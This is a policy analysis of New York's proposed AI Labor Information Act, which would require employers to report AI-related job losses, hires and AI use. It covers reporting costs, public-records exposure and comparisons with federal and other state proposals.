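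The bill doesn't provide for audits. If it did, an auditor could check how many people a company laid off, when it started using a chatbot and whether its managers had discussed the chatbot when planning the cuts. Emails about replacing the support team with software would make a report of zero jobs lost to AI hard to defend. But an auditor couldn't verify that lost orders alone would have led the company to cut 12 jobs, because that is a judgment about something that never happened.

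The department's best option is probably to link the reports to the quarterly payroll records it already receives, which show what each worker earned. Pay alone can't show whether a company that reported cutting hours really did so, because a worker who earns 20% less might have lost a day's work each week or taken a pay cut. Beech (2026) writes in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that a growing number of states also collect job titles, hours and work locations. If New York did the same, the department could check whether hours had fallen.

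Linked records would also let researchers estimate AI's effect without asking employers why jobs were lost. Suppose 200 insurers that use AI heavily cut their staff by 6% in a year, while 200 similar insurers that hardly use it cut theirs by 2%. If the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, AI accounts for the extra 4 percentage points, or about 2,000 jobs if the heavy users started with 50,000 employees. Palagashvili recommended that Congress link federal surveys to employment records for this kind of comparison. The New York bill's questions about how companies use AI could therefore be more valuable than its questions about lost jobs, provided NYSDOL asks about use precisely enough to tell heavy users from light ones.

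The comparison could still be misleading. Struggling insurers might adopt AI to save money, but their staff would have shrunk faster even without it. Or insurers that use AI might win customers from those that don't, which would then lay people off. That would narrow or even reverse the gap between the two groups, making AI look harmless even though it had led to layoffs.

No form can fully capture these effects on other companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) lists them among four reasons to distrust company reports. Another is that layoff counts miss hiring and other changes within a company. New York's bill partly addresses this by having employers report new hires and unfilled positions. The think tank also warned that AI can create new businesses, which don't appear in data from existing ones. A start-up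 that uses AI to do the work of 60 people with 12 would be too small to have to report in New York unless it was publicly traded.

Employers' reports would also miss people who start working for themselves. Palagashvili found that the number of self-employed people without employees rose by 20% between 2022–2023 and 2025 in the ten occupations most exposed to AI, while it hardly changed in the ten least exposed. She cautioned that this doesn't show that AI caused the increase. If it did, some of the jobs that employers would report as lost have become freelance work, which might pay better or much worse.

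### Data from the AI companies

Frazier suggested that New York consider working with AI labs to get more timely information on how people use AI, instead of relying mainly on employers' reports. The labs can see what people ask their systems to do. An employer may not know that its bookkeepers use a chatbot to reconcile accounts, but the company that runs the chatbot could find out how often people use it for bookkeeping.

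Usage data alone can't show whether anyone lost a job, so the most detailed version of the idea combines it with employment data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* (2025), also published by GovAI, proposed that the federal Department of Labor get anonymized usage statistics from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and data on jobs, pay and hiring from companies such as ADP and LinkedIn. Researchers would then link the two by occupation. If AI use for bookkeeping tripled and hiring of bookkeepers fell sharply relative to hiring of other office staff, that would be decent evidence that AI was reducing the number of jobs. Such evidence could also arrive much sooner than a yearly report.

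This would avoid asking each employer for a cause, but heavy use might mean either that AI is replacing bookkeepers or that bookkeepers find it helpful. Developers can't see how a company uses a model that it has downloaded and runs on its own computers. AI labs have a commercial and political interest in how their products appear to affect jobs, so the state would need a way to check their data. Data by occupation also wouldn't show much about a particular region unless the labs could identify where their users were.

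The bill lets NYSDOL demand more information about covered businesses' AI use, but it doesn't clearly let the department demand data on an AI lab's customers. New York would probably need voluntary agreements to get it. The federal Department of Labor's AI Workforce Hub is supposed to bring together public and private data on AI and work, and the state could ask to take part even if Hochul vetoed the bill. If she signs it, NYSDOL could use the data on AI use to check employers' answers, for example when an industry whose workers use AI heavily reports no effect on staffing.

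## What would reporting cost employers, and would it stay confidential?

Roughly 20,000 businesses with workplaces in New York would probably have to file a report each year. Most could prepare it in a few days for perhaps a couple of thousand dollars. The reports might not stay private, because the bill has no confidentiality clause and New York's public-records law doesn't clearly protect the numbers that employers would find most embarrassing.

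### How many businesses would have to file

New York had 37,441 firms with 20 to 499 employees in 2021, according to the U.S. Small Business Administration's *2024 Small Business Profile*, which uses Census Bureau counts. Firms with fewer than 500 employees made up 99.0% of the state's employers, which implies that about 4,600 had 500 or more. Many of the 37,441 wouldn't have to report because they had 50 or fewer employees.

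In 2016, New York had 36,325 firms with 20 to 99 employees and 7,901 with 100 to 499, according to Census data that the research service Wonder compiled. Firms in the smaller size group averaged about 38 employees. If the firms in that group with 50 or fewer employees averaged 30 and the rest averaged 68, about a fifth of the group had more than 50.

| Employees | Firms in New York | Basis |
|---|---|---|
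| 51 to 99 | About 7,300 | Estimate from 2016 data |
| 100 to 499 | 7,901 | 2016 count |
| 500 or more | About 4,600 | Estimate from 2021 data |
| Total | About 19,800 | |

On these figures, the April amendment that lowered the threshold from 100 employees to 50 increased the number of reports the bill would require by almost 60%. But the added firms employ only about 500,000 people, or 6% of the workers in the 2016 count.

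The total could easily be off by a few thousand. The number of firms with 20 to 499 employees fell by 15% between 2016 and 2021, and if the number with 51 to 499 fell at the same rate, the total would be about 17,400. But the 2021 count may have been unusually low. The Census Bureau counts employees in the week of March 12, according to its *About this Program*, and many restaurants and theaters had not recovered from the pandemic by March 2021.

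The Census figures also include national companies with only a few employees in New York. The Census Bureau's *Number of Firms, Number of Establishments, Employment, and Annual Payroll* lists 1,410 firms with 500 or more employees in Washington, D.C., in 2017, but they averaged only 196 employees there. The bureau evidently classified them by their nationwide staff. Counting staff nationwide also fits a literal reading of the bill, which doesn't require the fifty employees to work in New York. If NYSDOL counted only New York employees, fewer firms would have to file.

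The number could also be higher or lower for other reasons. The Census counts leave out companies that sell to New Yorkers but have no workplace in the state, and the bill could cover thousands of them if "doing business" is read literally. But 5,127 of the firms with 20 to 499 employees are in health care and social assistance, and some of those are nonprofits that might not count as businesses.

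*Number of Private Sector Firms, by Size*, from the health policy research group KFF, gives a much higher figure of 103,161 New York firms with 50 or more employees in 2024. It probably counts each branch or store of a large company separately. It can't be a count of companies, because the Census data show only about 42,000 firms with 20 or more employees.

### Preparing a report

The bill lists what employers would have to report but not what records they should keep, so lawyers and HR groups have offered advice. Workplace Privacy Report recommends a program that tracks the AI tools an organization and its vendors use. The CHRO Association suggests tagging layoffs, merged roles, hiring freezes and cuts in hours by their relationship to AI. Thompson Coburn tells employers to evaluate their AI use. Employers could ignore all of this advice without breaking the law, and law firms that sell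 compliance work have some reason to recommend more than the minimum.

Suppose an insurance brokerage in Syracuse has 80 employees. It could start its list of AI tools with the ones it pays for, but it would also need to check its other software for AI features. Its phone system might transcribe calls, its hiring software might rank applicants, and a vendor might have switched on either feature mid-year without anyone at the brokerage noticing. The brokerage would find most of these features by emailing each vendor. A short staff survey might reveal the free chatbots that employees use on their own.

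The brokerage could record why its staffing changed by adding a question to the form that managers already fill in when they hire someone, lay someone off or change someone's hours. Managers could say whether AI played a part and, if so, which tool was involved and how. Answering would take a minute, and the HR director wouldn't have to ask managers in February to remember decisions from the previous spring.

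Vacancies are harder to report because leaving a job empty creates no paperwork. The CHRO Association singled out unfilled positions as especially difficult to attribute to AI. The brokerage could have managers review any job left empty for three months and record whether they still plan to fill it.

Someone would then have to combine what the HR director knows about who left with what the IT manager knows about the company's software. It would be sensible for one person to check the report against any layoff notice the company has filed before signing off on it. A listed company should also compare the report with what it has told investors.

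The brokerage would answer the questions on oversight and sensitive data by describing who checks the AI's work, which tools handle customers' medical or financial details, where the vendor stores them and who can see them. It may already have much of this in writing because New York's financial regulator requires licensed firms to have cybersecurity policies, while a furniture maker of the same size might have none of it written down.

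No one seems to have published an estimate of what reporting would cost. As a rough guess, if the average business spent 30 hours on its first report, at $60 an hour, it would spend $1,800, and 20,000 businesses would spend $36 million. These businesses employ about 6 million people in New York, so the cost would be about $6 per job. A roofing company that uses no AI might need two hours, and a large bank several hundred. Later reports should cost less, unless the questions change.

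The short notice before the first deadline may bother employers more than the cost. New York City is giving employers much more time under a new law that will require them to report pay data. According to Reed Smith's *What's new in New York employment law*, the mayor had until December 4, 2026 to choose an agency to run the program, the agency then has up to a year to design a form, and employers get another year after that.

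### The Business Council's objections

The Business Council of New York State called the bill "logistically unfeasible" and objected that employers couldn't separate AI's effects from other causes. Its memo quoted the "increased use" wording, which the sponsors had dropped in January. The memo also correctly gave the threshold of 50 employees, which appeared only in the final print, so the Council may have updated an older memo without rechecking the quotation.

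The mistake weakens the argument only a little. Under the final wording, employers would not have to work out whether their AI use has grown, but they would still have to decide whether AI contributed to a layoff. A company that keeps notes during the year can at least make the estimate the bill calls for. The numbers would often be rough, which is a bigger problem for the people using them than for the employers supplying them.

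The Council also accused the state of "punishing businesses for failing to report data that cannot be cleanly isolated". This seems wrong, because the fine is for failing to report, and a rough estimate is still a report. A company that missed the deadline could file one during the cure period. The commissioner decides whether the company has fixed the problem, so a strict commissioner could reject an estimate that looked careless, but the bill doesn't set a standard of accuracy that an honest company could fail.

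The Council's objection to NYSDOL's power to add questions is stronger. The new questions would have to concern AI's effects on hiring and business, but "business impacts" could cover a company's savings, prices or profits. The department could also add a question in January about the year that had just ended, when it would be too late for employers to start keeping the records they needed to answer it. NYSDOL could remove most of this worry by publishing new questions before the year they cover begins.

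The memo also warned of a "chilling effect" on AI adoption. But businesses that don't use AI would have to file too, so giving it up would save a company only the time it takes to describe its tools. That extra work might discourage a 60-person firm from trying several cheap tools it didn't much need, but it wouldn't stop an insurer from buying software that saves it $2 million a year.

Whittaker reported that Senator Borrello made a related argument on the Senate floor, saying New York is already "driving enough businesses out of this state." But a company that left Buffalo for Pennsylvania and kept its New York customers might still be doing business in the state and have to file.

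The Council complained that the bill offers employers "no tangible path to workforce development", and it's true that the bill doesn't pay for any training. The sponsors answer that the state needs the data first to decide where training should go. The Council's two other arguments are that federal law will soon override the bill and that reporting could expose trade secrets.

### What the public could ask to see

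The Council feared that even combined figures could reveal how companies use technology. The New York State Senate's text of the bill doesn't forbid NYSDOL from naming a company or releasing a company's report. Supporters can reply that NYSDOL would publish combined figures, but the bill says only what the yearly summary must include and doesn't limit it to that.

Anyone could also request individual reports under the state's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL). State courts presume that the public can see records a state agency uses in its work, subject to "narrowly defined exceptions", as an appeals court repeated in 2025. One exception covers trade secrets, and also other information from a business if releasing it "would cause substantial injury to the competitive position" of that business.

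A trade secret is roughly a method or body of information that gives a company an advantage because its competitors don't know it. A company that proves it has one doesn't also have to prove that disclosure would hurt it. In a case involving Verizon, reproduced on FindLaw, a court found that all but three of the disputed documents were trade secrets and exempt from disclosure for that reason alone.

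For other business information, a company has to show that it faces actual competition and that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm, according to an earlier ruling on FindLaw. A general fear of harm isn't enough. The state's Insurance Department refused a 2004 request for car insurers' reports on how many policies they had in each ZIP code, according to FindLaw. New York's highest court sided with the requester in 2008 because the insurers had not given specific evidence that disclosure would harm them.

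Companies sometimes win these disputes. MBIA, which insures bonds, gave a state regulator details of its transactions and asked for confidentiality, according to Mondaq. An investment firm later requested a wide range of records about MBIA's finances. The regulator released many of them but withheld some of the more detailed information, and a court upheld that decision.

The staffing estimates look more like the insurers' policy counts than like MBIA's transactions. If an insurer reported that AI had displaced 40 claims clerks, it would be hard to show how a rival could use the number to take customers. The insurer would probably worry more about bad press or an angry workforce, and FOIL's business exemption doesn't cover either.

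| Part of the report | Would the exemption probably protect it? |
|---|---|
| Number of employees displaced, hired or not replaced | No, unless the company could show how rivals would use it |
| A general objective, such as "improve customer service" | No |
| A detailed account of how AI sets prices or runs a production line | Yes, if competitors don't already know the method |
| Storage and access protections for sensitive data | Uncertain, though a separate FOIL exemption for computer security might apply |

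NYSDOL could redact a secret pricing method and release the rest of the report. A company would be wise to leave its trade secrets out, since the bill asks only for descriptions of objectives, not technical details.

The New York Department of Labor already has a procedure for such claims. Under its *Records containing trade secrets*, an officer must notify the company before deciding whether to keep a record secret. The company then has 10 business days to explain in writing why the record should stay secret, and the officer has seven business days after that to decide. The company can appeal to the labor commissioner and then go to court. The department must keep the record in a secure place until 15 days after a final refusal.

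This process works for one disputed file but could become very slow for 20,000. If the form had a box for claiming trade-secret protection, cautious lawyers would tell every client to tick it. If a newspaper then asked for all the reports, NYSDOL could have to send thousands of notices and rule on each claim. The department might take months to release anything, and a small company that forgot to tick the box might see its report released before that of a bank that had ticked it.

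### When a total reveals one company

Even if NYSDOL kept every report private, its yearly breakdown by sector, region and size could reveal what some firms reported. New York had only 33 mining firms and 21 farming, forestry and fishing firms with 20 to 499 employees in 2021, according to the U.S. Small Business Administration, and some of those would be too small to have to report. If NYSDOL split the mining firms among the ten regions it uses for labor statistics, each region would have about three, and perhaps only one or two with more than 50 employees.

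Suppose only two quarries in a region have to report, and the summary shows that AI displaced 60 quarry workers there. Anyone could see that the number came from those two companies. If one had reported 45, its managers could subtract and learn that their competitor had reported 15.

Hiding the figure for that region might not be enough. If the summary showed 100 displaced mining workers statewide and 40 in the other nine regions combined, a reader could work out the missing 60. NYSDOL would have to hide a second region's figure or combine several regions.

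Statistical agencies often deal with this problem. The Census Bureau checks that its tables of firms by state and size don't disclose confidential information, and it changes many of the figures slightly so that nobody can recover an exact number for one company. NYSDOL could require at least five companies in every published group, with no company accounting for more than half of the total. The bill would allow this, because NYSDOL could report by sector, region and size in three separate tables instead of combining them. The state would lose some detail about small industries, but a figure based on only two companies wouldn't reveal much about AI anyway.

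### Lawsuits, unions and investors

A report could cause trouble for an employer even if the public never saw it. In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, so a worker's lawyer wouldn't need FOIL to get a report. Suppose a company told a 60-year-old bookkeeper that it was firing her for poor work, then counted her in its report as displaced by AI. If she sued for age discrimination, she could use the count to argue that the company had lied about why it fired her. The notes behind the report might help her even more, because they would name her job. The bill doesn't give workers a right to sue over the report itself.

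Unions might also want the figures. A union negotiating severance pay for call-center workers would have a stronger case if the company had told the state that AI had displaced 200 of them. The union could also cite NYSDOL's published totals for the industry, but the company could reply that its own experience was different.

Investors could compare a listed company's report with its public statements. Oracle, for example, has told investors that AI led to staff cuts. If it reported zero displaced employees to New York, shareholders might ask which account was true. The mismatch wouldn't prove that Oracle had misled anyone, because both accounts could be true if the cuts were outside New York and the company counted only its workers in the state.

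These risks give employers another reason to report low numbers or keep as few notes as possible. A confidentiality clause would help, and Section 537 of New York's Labor Law could serve as a model. It generally keeps the information employers file for unemployment insurance away from the public and out of court cases that don't involve the labor commissioner. The legislature could give AI reports the same protection. NYSDOL probably couldn't do this itself by promising confidentiality on the form, because an agency's promise doesn't override FOIL.

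If the reports were secret, journalists could no longer compare a bank's report of zero with its boasts about replacing staff, and NYSDOL might not have enough people to make those comparisons itself. The clause could let the department share reports with university researchers who agreed not to identify any company. The researchers could look for suspicious answers, and employers would have less reason to fear that honest answers would end up in the news.

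## How does it compare with other plans to track AI's effect on jobs?

In October 2026, Connecticut began requiring employers to tell the state whether a mass layoff was related to AI, and California has passed a similar law. California also uses unemployment claims, rather than employer reports, to track AI's possible effect on jobs. In Congress, a bipartisan bill would make large companies report on AI and jobs every quarter. New York's bill would go further than the two state laws by requiring employers to report every year, even if they hadn't laid anyone off.

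### The closest federal bill

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 3108, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, on November 5, 2025. According to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill*, the senators cited a warning from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Hinchey introduced her bill two months later. It would require employers to report three of the same counts as the federal bill (jobs lost, people hired and positions left unfilled), so she may have borrowed the idea.

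Publicly traded companies and federal agencies would have to report. The US labor secretary would have 180 days to decide which private companies must also report, considering factors such as their staff, revenue and industry. A threshold of 5,000 employees, for example, would leave out most of the roughly 15,000 firms with 51 to 499 employees that New York's bill would probably cover.

Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, each company or agency would report how many:

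- people it laid off "substantially due to" AI replacing or automating their work
- people it hired substantially because it was adopting AI
- positions it decided not to fill, again substantially because AI had replaced or automated the work
- people it was retraining substantially because of AI

The federal bill's retraining count would be useful in New York because the state bill's sponsors want to know where to fund training. But the federal bill leaves out cuts in hours and doesn't require companies to describe how they use AI. Like New York's bill, it would let the government add questions.

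S. 3108 is more precise than New York's bill in several places. Companies would count only jobs in the United States and give an industry code for each figure. New York's bill doesn't require employers to report their industry or where the affected jobs were. The federal bill also uses a definition of AI from a 2020 law, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people have set. That is broad enough to include a bank's twenty-year-old fraud models, but every bank would be using the same definition.

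The layoff count is also narrower than New York's, because it includes only people whose work AI has taken over. A software company that laid off 500 salespeople to pay for computing power would report none of them. Under New York's wording, the company could argue either that it had to report them or that it didn't.

An unfilled position would count only if someone had held it during the previous quarter. This would stop a company from reporting the same vacancy every year, but a company could still count one job twice. If a clerk quit in February and the company decided that month not to replace her, the job would belong in the first-quarter report, because she held it in the fall, and arguably in the second-quarter report, because she held it in January.

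The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official unemployment rate, would publish a summary within 60 days of the end of each quarter, along with "the data underlying such reports". Every other quarter, it would also analyze AI's net effect on jobs. The bill calls for confidentiality procedures for private companies but not for listed ones, so the bureau might publish listed companies' figures by name. This may be why Kertai worried about a public list of AI layoffs. The bill sets no penalty for failing to report.

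In June 2026, two House Democrats and a Republican introduced a companion bill, H.R. 9352, with the same provisions. One of the Democrats, Steven Horsford of Nevada, said too many companies were using AI "as cover to push workers out" (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026). If he is right, companies could repeat that excuse in their reports.

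S. 3108 appears to be stuck in the Senate's labor committee, where Policy Soup's bill-tracking page, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), still lists it. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they pass first.

### Other bills in Congress

S. 3108 was one of six bills on AI and work that GovAI counted in Congress between March 15, 2025, and March 15, 2026. The others were the Workforce of the Future Act, the Economy of the Future Commission Act, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act, the AI Workforce Training Act and the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. The bills mainly aimed to improve data and expand training.

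GovAI doubted that the government could reliably identify either the workers AI was likely to displace or the layoffs it had already caused. Retraining programs depend on knowing which workers are likely to be displaced. If a state retrained 1,000 bookkeepers and AI then displaced translators, it would have spent the money on the wrong people. GovAI warned that overreacting could waste resources in this way, while preparing too little could leave workers without help.

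The PREPARE Act relies more on surveys than S. 3108 does. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in December 2025, and Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, supports it. The bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, encourage companies to share data voluntarily and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). It would also have the Labor Department track how workers move between jobs that AI affects. Employers' reports can't show this because companies rarely know what happens to workers after they leave.

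In April 2026, Warner also tried a voluntary approach. He and Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), under which AI developers and their business customers could choose to give the Labor Department combined workforce data. A developer can see how thousands of customers use its product, which no single employer can do. But developers whose data made AI look harmful to workers would have the least reason to take part.

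A much larger proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would add AI to federal layoff notices. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a 269-page draft in June. If AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the employer would have to describe the AI, estimate what percentage of the job losses it caused and explain any retraining it had offered, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026). The draft would protect employers that made reasonable estimates in good faith. It would also give the labor secretary 300 days to explain how to decide whether AI was a substantial factor, while NYSDOL might have only about 60 days to write its whole form.

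### California's unemployment tracker

In June 2026, California launched an online tool that looks for signs of AI job losses in unemployment claims. The state's Employment Development Department built it with the California Policy Lab, a research group at the University of California. The tool sorts claims by how exposed each person's last job was to AI, using measures such as whether AI could do some of the job's tasks.

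Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 people who claim benefits in a month come from highly exposed jobs. If that number rose to 8,000 while claims from everyone else stayed the same, the exposed group's share would rise from 10% to about 15%. The state would know that something had happened to those occupations, but the cause could be AI or something else, such as a slump in the technology industry.

California's tracker showed no evidence of a statewide surge in layoffs from jobs highly exposed to AI through May 2026, according to the California Center for Population Research's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* (2026). But unemployment claims rose among college graduates, people in the San Francisco Bay Area and some groups of technology workers, according to TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker, finds no statewide layoff surge*. AI's effects might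 well appear first in these groups, which would also suffer most if technology companies were cutting back for other reasons.

The tracker's biggest advantage is speed. The California Policy Lab updates it every month and lets anyone download the data, according to the lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*. Employers have no new forms to fill in, so they have no chance to give misleading answers. The data can also be broken down by age, education, industry and region, among other things.

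The tracker's main weakness is that people appear in it only after they lose a job and claim benefits. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) acknowledges that claims reflect laid-off workers who don't quickly find new jobs. Graduates who can't find work usually can't claim, and neither can most people who quit, even when their employers don't replace them. Palagashvili told senators in July that the data on young workers in exposed fields was "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs", Roll Call reported. If so, the tracker could miss much of AI's effect.

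New York could probably build a similar tracker whether or not Hochul signs the bill, because NYSDOL already handles the state's unemployment claims.

### Layoff notices in other states

California's new law, SB 951, adds AI to the notices employers must already file before large layoffs, relocations and closures. It applies when AI or other automation "wholly or substantially" causes the displacement by replacing or automating jobs, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The state's main labor federation sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and possible penalties.

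An earlier version would have created a separate duty to give at least 60 days' notice when AI caused "significant workforce disruption", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law keeps the existing thresholds and penalties, as Littler noted, so it will miss small layoffs and gradual attrition.

Connecticut's wording is broader. Since October 1, employers filing federal layoff notices have had to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI "or another technological change", according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*. An employer could therefore answer yes because of a chatbot or a new conveyor belt. New York's layoff form requires employers that tick the technology box to name the technology.

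Connecticut will also study other ways to track AI-related layoffs and AI's effect on entry-level jobs, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. That seems wise, because no company ticked New York's box in its first year.

In Illinois, Senator Mike Simmons proposed requiring employers to report how many people they laid off "substantially due to" AI, using almost the same words as S. 3108. Any state report on mass layoffs would have to include the reasons for them. The bill has had no recorded action since it went to a Senate subcommittee on March 4, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3571* (2026). MultiState reports that lawmakers in Pennsylvania and Minnesota have introduced similar bills.

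### New Jersey's advance warning

New Jersey's proposal is the most demanding. Assemblyman William Moen introduced the *New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act* in June 2026. Employers with at least 100 employees in the state would have to give 90 days' notice before introducing or expanding an AI system that they reasonably expected to eliminate, reduce or materially restructure 25 or more positions within a year. The notice would list the types of jobs affected and the employer's plans for the workers.

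The fine would depend on how many workers were affected and how late the notice was. An employer whose new system affected 200 people would owe $100,000 for giving notice one day late and $600,000 for giving none. New York's fine for failing to report would be the same whether AI had displaced two people or 2,000.

Employers that had filed a notice in the previous two years would also submit a yearly forecast. The New York Fed's surveys suggest that employers are bad at predicting AI layoffs, but Moen's bill partly avoids this problem by limiting the forecast to changes an employer has already committed to.

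The most promising feature of New Jersey's bill is a way to catch employers that don't file notices. The state could compare the notices with unemployment claims and question a company if the claims suggested that at least 25 people had lost their jobs within a year. The company would have 20 business days to show that it had filed a notice, that AI wasn't the cause, or that too few people had left to require a notice. If it didn't, the state would presume a violation.

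However, this check would apply only in industries where AI had displaced at least 5% of workers within two years. If the state used employers' notices to measure that percentage, an industry whose employers filed very few might never reach 5%, and those employers would escape the check.

### The plans side by side

| Plan | Who reports | How often | What it counts | Causal test | Penalty | What becomes public | Status in December 2026 |
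|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Businesses with more than 50 employees; all listed companies | Yearly | Jobs and hours lost or added; unfilled positions; AI use | "In full or in part" | Up to $500 a day | Yearly summary | Awaiting the governor |
| S. 3108 (federal) | Listed companies, federal agencies, some private companies | Quarterly | Layoffs, hires, unfilled positions, retraining | "Substantially due" | None | Summaries and underlying data | In committee |
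| California tracker | No new employer reports | Monthly | Unemployment claims by AI exposure | None | None | Charts and data | Running since June |
| California SB 951 | Employers filing state layoff notices | At each large layoff | AI's role in the layoff | "Wholly or substantially" | Existing penalties for notices | Unclear | Signed September 30 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Employers filing federal layoff notices | At each large layoff | Whether technology was involved | "Related to" | Unclear | Unclear | In force since October 1 |
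| New Jersey A5316 | Employers with at least 100 employees in the state | Before AI affects 25 or more positions; then yearly forecasts | Positions affected; plans for workers | Reasonably expected result of AI | $500 to $3,000 per worker | Every notice; yearly dashboard | Introduced in June |
| Illinois SB 3571 | Employers filing state layoff notices | At each large layoff | Number laid off | "Substantially due" | Existing penalties for notices | Reasons, in any public layoff report | In a subcommittee |

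### Employers' reports or government records

Suppose again that an insurer with 2,000 employees in one office uses AI to replace 40 clerks, leaves another 60 jobs empty when people quit, and hires ten engineers. New York's report would include all three numbers. S. 3108 would capture roughly the same numbers if the insurer was publicly traded and AI was a big enough cause. California's tracker might pick up the 40 clerks, if they claimed benefits, but not the 60 people who quit. The insurer wouldn't have to file a layoff notice in California, Connecticut or Illinois, because a layoff of 40 people out of 2,000 is too small to require one. In New Jersey, the insurer would have to announce the changes in advance if its managers expected AI to eliminate at least 25 positions.

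If employers were evasive, the tracker would work better than employer reports. An insurer that replaced 40 clerks with AI could tell the state that AI displaced nobody, but it couldn't stop the clerks from claiming unemployment benefits, which would show up in government records. Government records are better for spotting a change, while employers are better placed to explain it, so a state would ideally use both. New Jersey's plan does this by checking employers' reports against unemployment claims, but New York's bill doesn't.

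S. 3108 offers another compromise by letting the labor secretary add its questions to an existing government survey. Employers would have one less form to fill out, which might partly answer Kertai's complaint about duplication. Palagashvili would also have employers add occupations to the wage records they already file, so that researchers could see "which specific jobs are growing or shrinking", according to Roll Call. This would help reveal the insurer's 60 empty jobs, because the records would show fewer clerks on its payroll even though nobody had claimed benefits.

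### Yearly or quarterly

Under S. 3108, a job lost between January and March would appear in figures published by May 30, two to five months later. Under New York's bill, the delay would be six to eighteen months. Managers would also find it easier to remember why they cut a job in the last three months than in the last year.

But companies would have to file four times as often. That would be a lot of work for an 80-person insurance brokerage, though S. 3108 directs the secretary to keep the reporting in proportion to a private company's size. Quarterly figures would also fluctuate more, because one bank's layoffs could dominate a region's total and stores hire extra staff before Christmas.

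Quarterly reports from the largest employers and yearly reports from the rest would be a reasonable compromise. New York's bill sets a yearly deadline for everyone. NYSDOL can add questions to the report, but it probably couldn't use that power to make anyone file more often.

### "In part" or "substantially"

These two phrases could produce very different totals from the same layoffs. Suppose ten insurers each lay off 100 people, 30 of whom would have kept their jobs without AI. AI therefore eliminated 300 jobs. Under New York's "in part", the insurers would report 1,000. Under "substantially", they might all decide that AI was a minor cause and report zero.

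The word "substantially" in S. 3108 would exclude layoffs at a retailer that closes 20 stores mainly because of rent. But S. 3108 doesn't define the word, and a company that didn't want to report AI layoffs could nearly always find a bigger cause, such as weak sales or high costs. With "in part" instead, the company would find it harder to justify reporting no AI layoffs.

A percentage would be more accurate than either phrase, if employers could estimate it. In this example, each insurer would report 100 layoffs and attribute 30% of them to AI, which gives the correct total of 300. The Great American AI Act and Senator Cooney's bill both take this approach. NYSDOL could also ask employers how many of their "in part" layoffs were substantially due to AI, so that New York's figures could be compared with national ones if Congress passed S. 3108.

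### Would New York be first?

New York's bill is the first of its kind only in a fairly narrow sense. Its sponsors call it "first-in-the-nation legislation" that will make private employers report how AI is affecting the workforce and business practices, according to the New York State Senate. But Connecticut already requires employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs, and Fisher Phillips' *Connecticut Employers Need to Prepare for New Workplace AI Law* describes it as "one of the first states" to do so. New York itself has asked about technology on layoff notices since 2025. California officials also call their tracker first in the nation, as does the labor federation behind SB 951 of its bills.

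If Hochul signs the bill, New York would apparently be the first state to require regular reports on AI's effect on jobs from employers that haven't had a mass layoff, and the first to require employers to count hires and unfilled positions. NYSDOL would have no other state's form to copy, but it could borrow definitions. New Jersey's bill, for example, excludes "basic rule-based automation" that doesn't learn or adapt, which would probably settle whether an ordinary self-checkout machine counts as AI.

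## What could stop or change the bill?

Governor Hochul could veto the AI Labor Information Act or sign it on the condition that legislators change it in 2027. By early December, she had apparently done neither. If the bill becomes law, Congress could override it or a court could strike down part of it, but neither seems likely before the first reports are due.

### Where the bill stands

The latest news report on the bill, *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, appeared on September 4, when Hochul had not yet made a decision. The bill was probably not among the 61 she decided on in November, when she signed 40 and vetoed 21. Clark's summary of that batch mentions Hinchey, but right after Assemblymember David Weprin. Clark seems to list sponsors in pairs, so she was probably mentioned for a different bill. The summary doesn't cover all 61 bills, so it can't rule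 out a decision on the AI bill. But unions and business groups have both lobbied over that bill, so a decision would probably have made the news.

The wait is weak evidence of what Hochul thinks of the bill. The legislature passed more than 750 bills this year, and she had signed only about 175 of them by September 2 (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). She often leaves the larger or more controversial ones until late in the year. In 2025, she had acted on all but one of 856 bills by the last week of December, City & State (2025) reported, after requesting more than 100 of them from the legislature shortly before.

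In June, the law firm Thompson Coburn noted that Governor Hochul had taken no public position on the bill. The firm thought she might ask the legislature to send it to her early, because the state labor department would need time to write the forms. She doesn't seem to have done so.

### How long she has

After both chambers pass a bill, the governor can ask the legislature to delay sending it to her until later in the year, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). Her time limit starts only when the bill arrives. She then has 10 days to act if the legislature is in session and 30 days if it isn't, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Under the state constitution, Sundays don't count toward the 10 days. The legislature usually stays formally in session long after its members go home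 in June, so the shorter limit normally applies in the fall.

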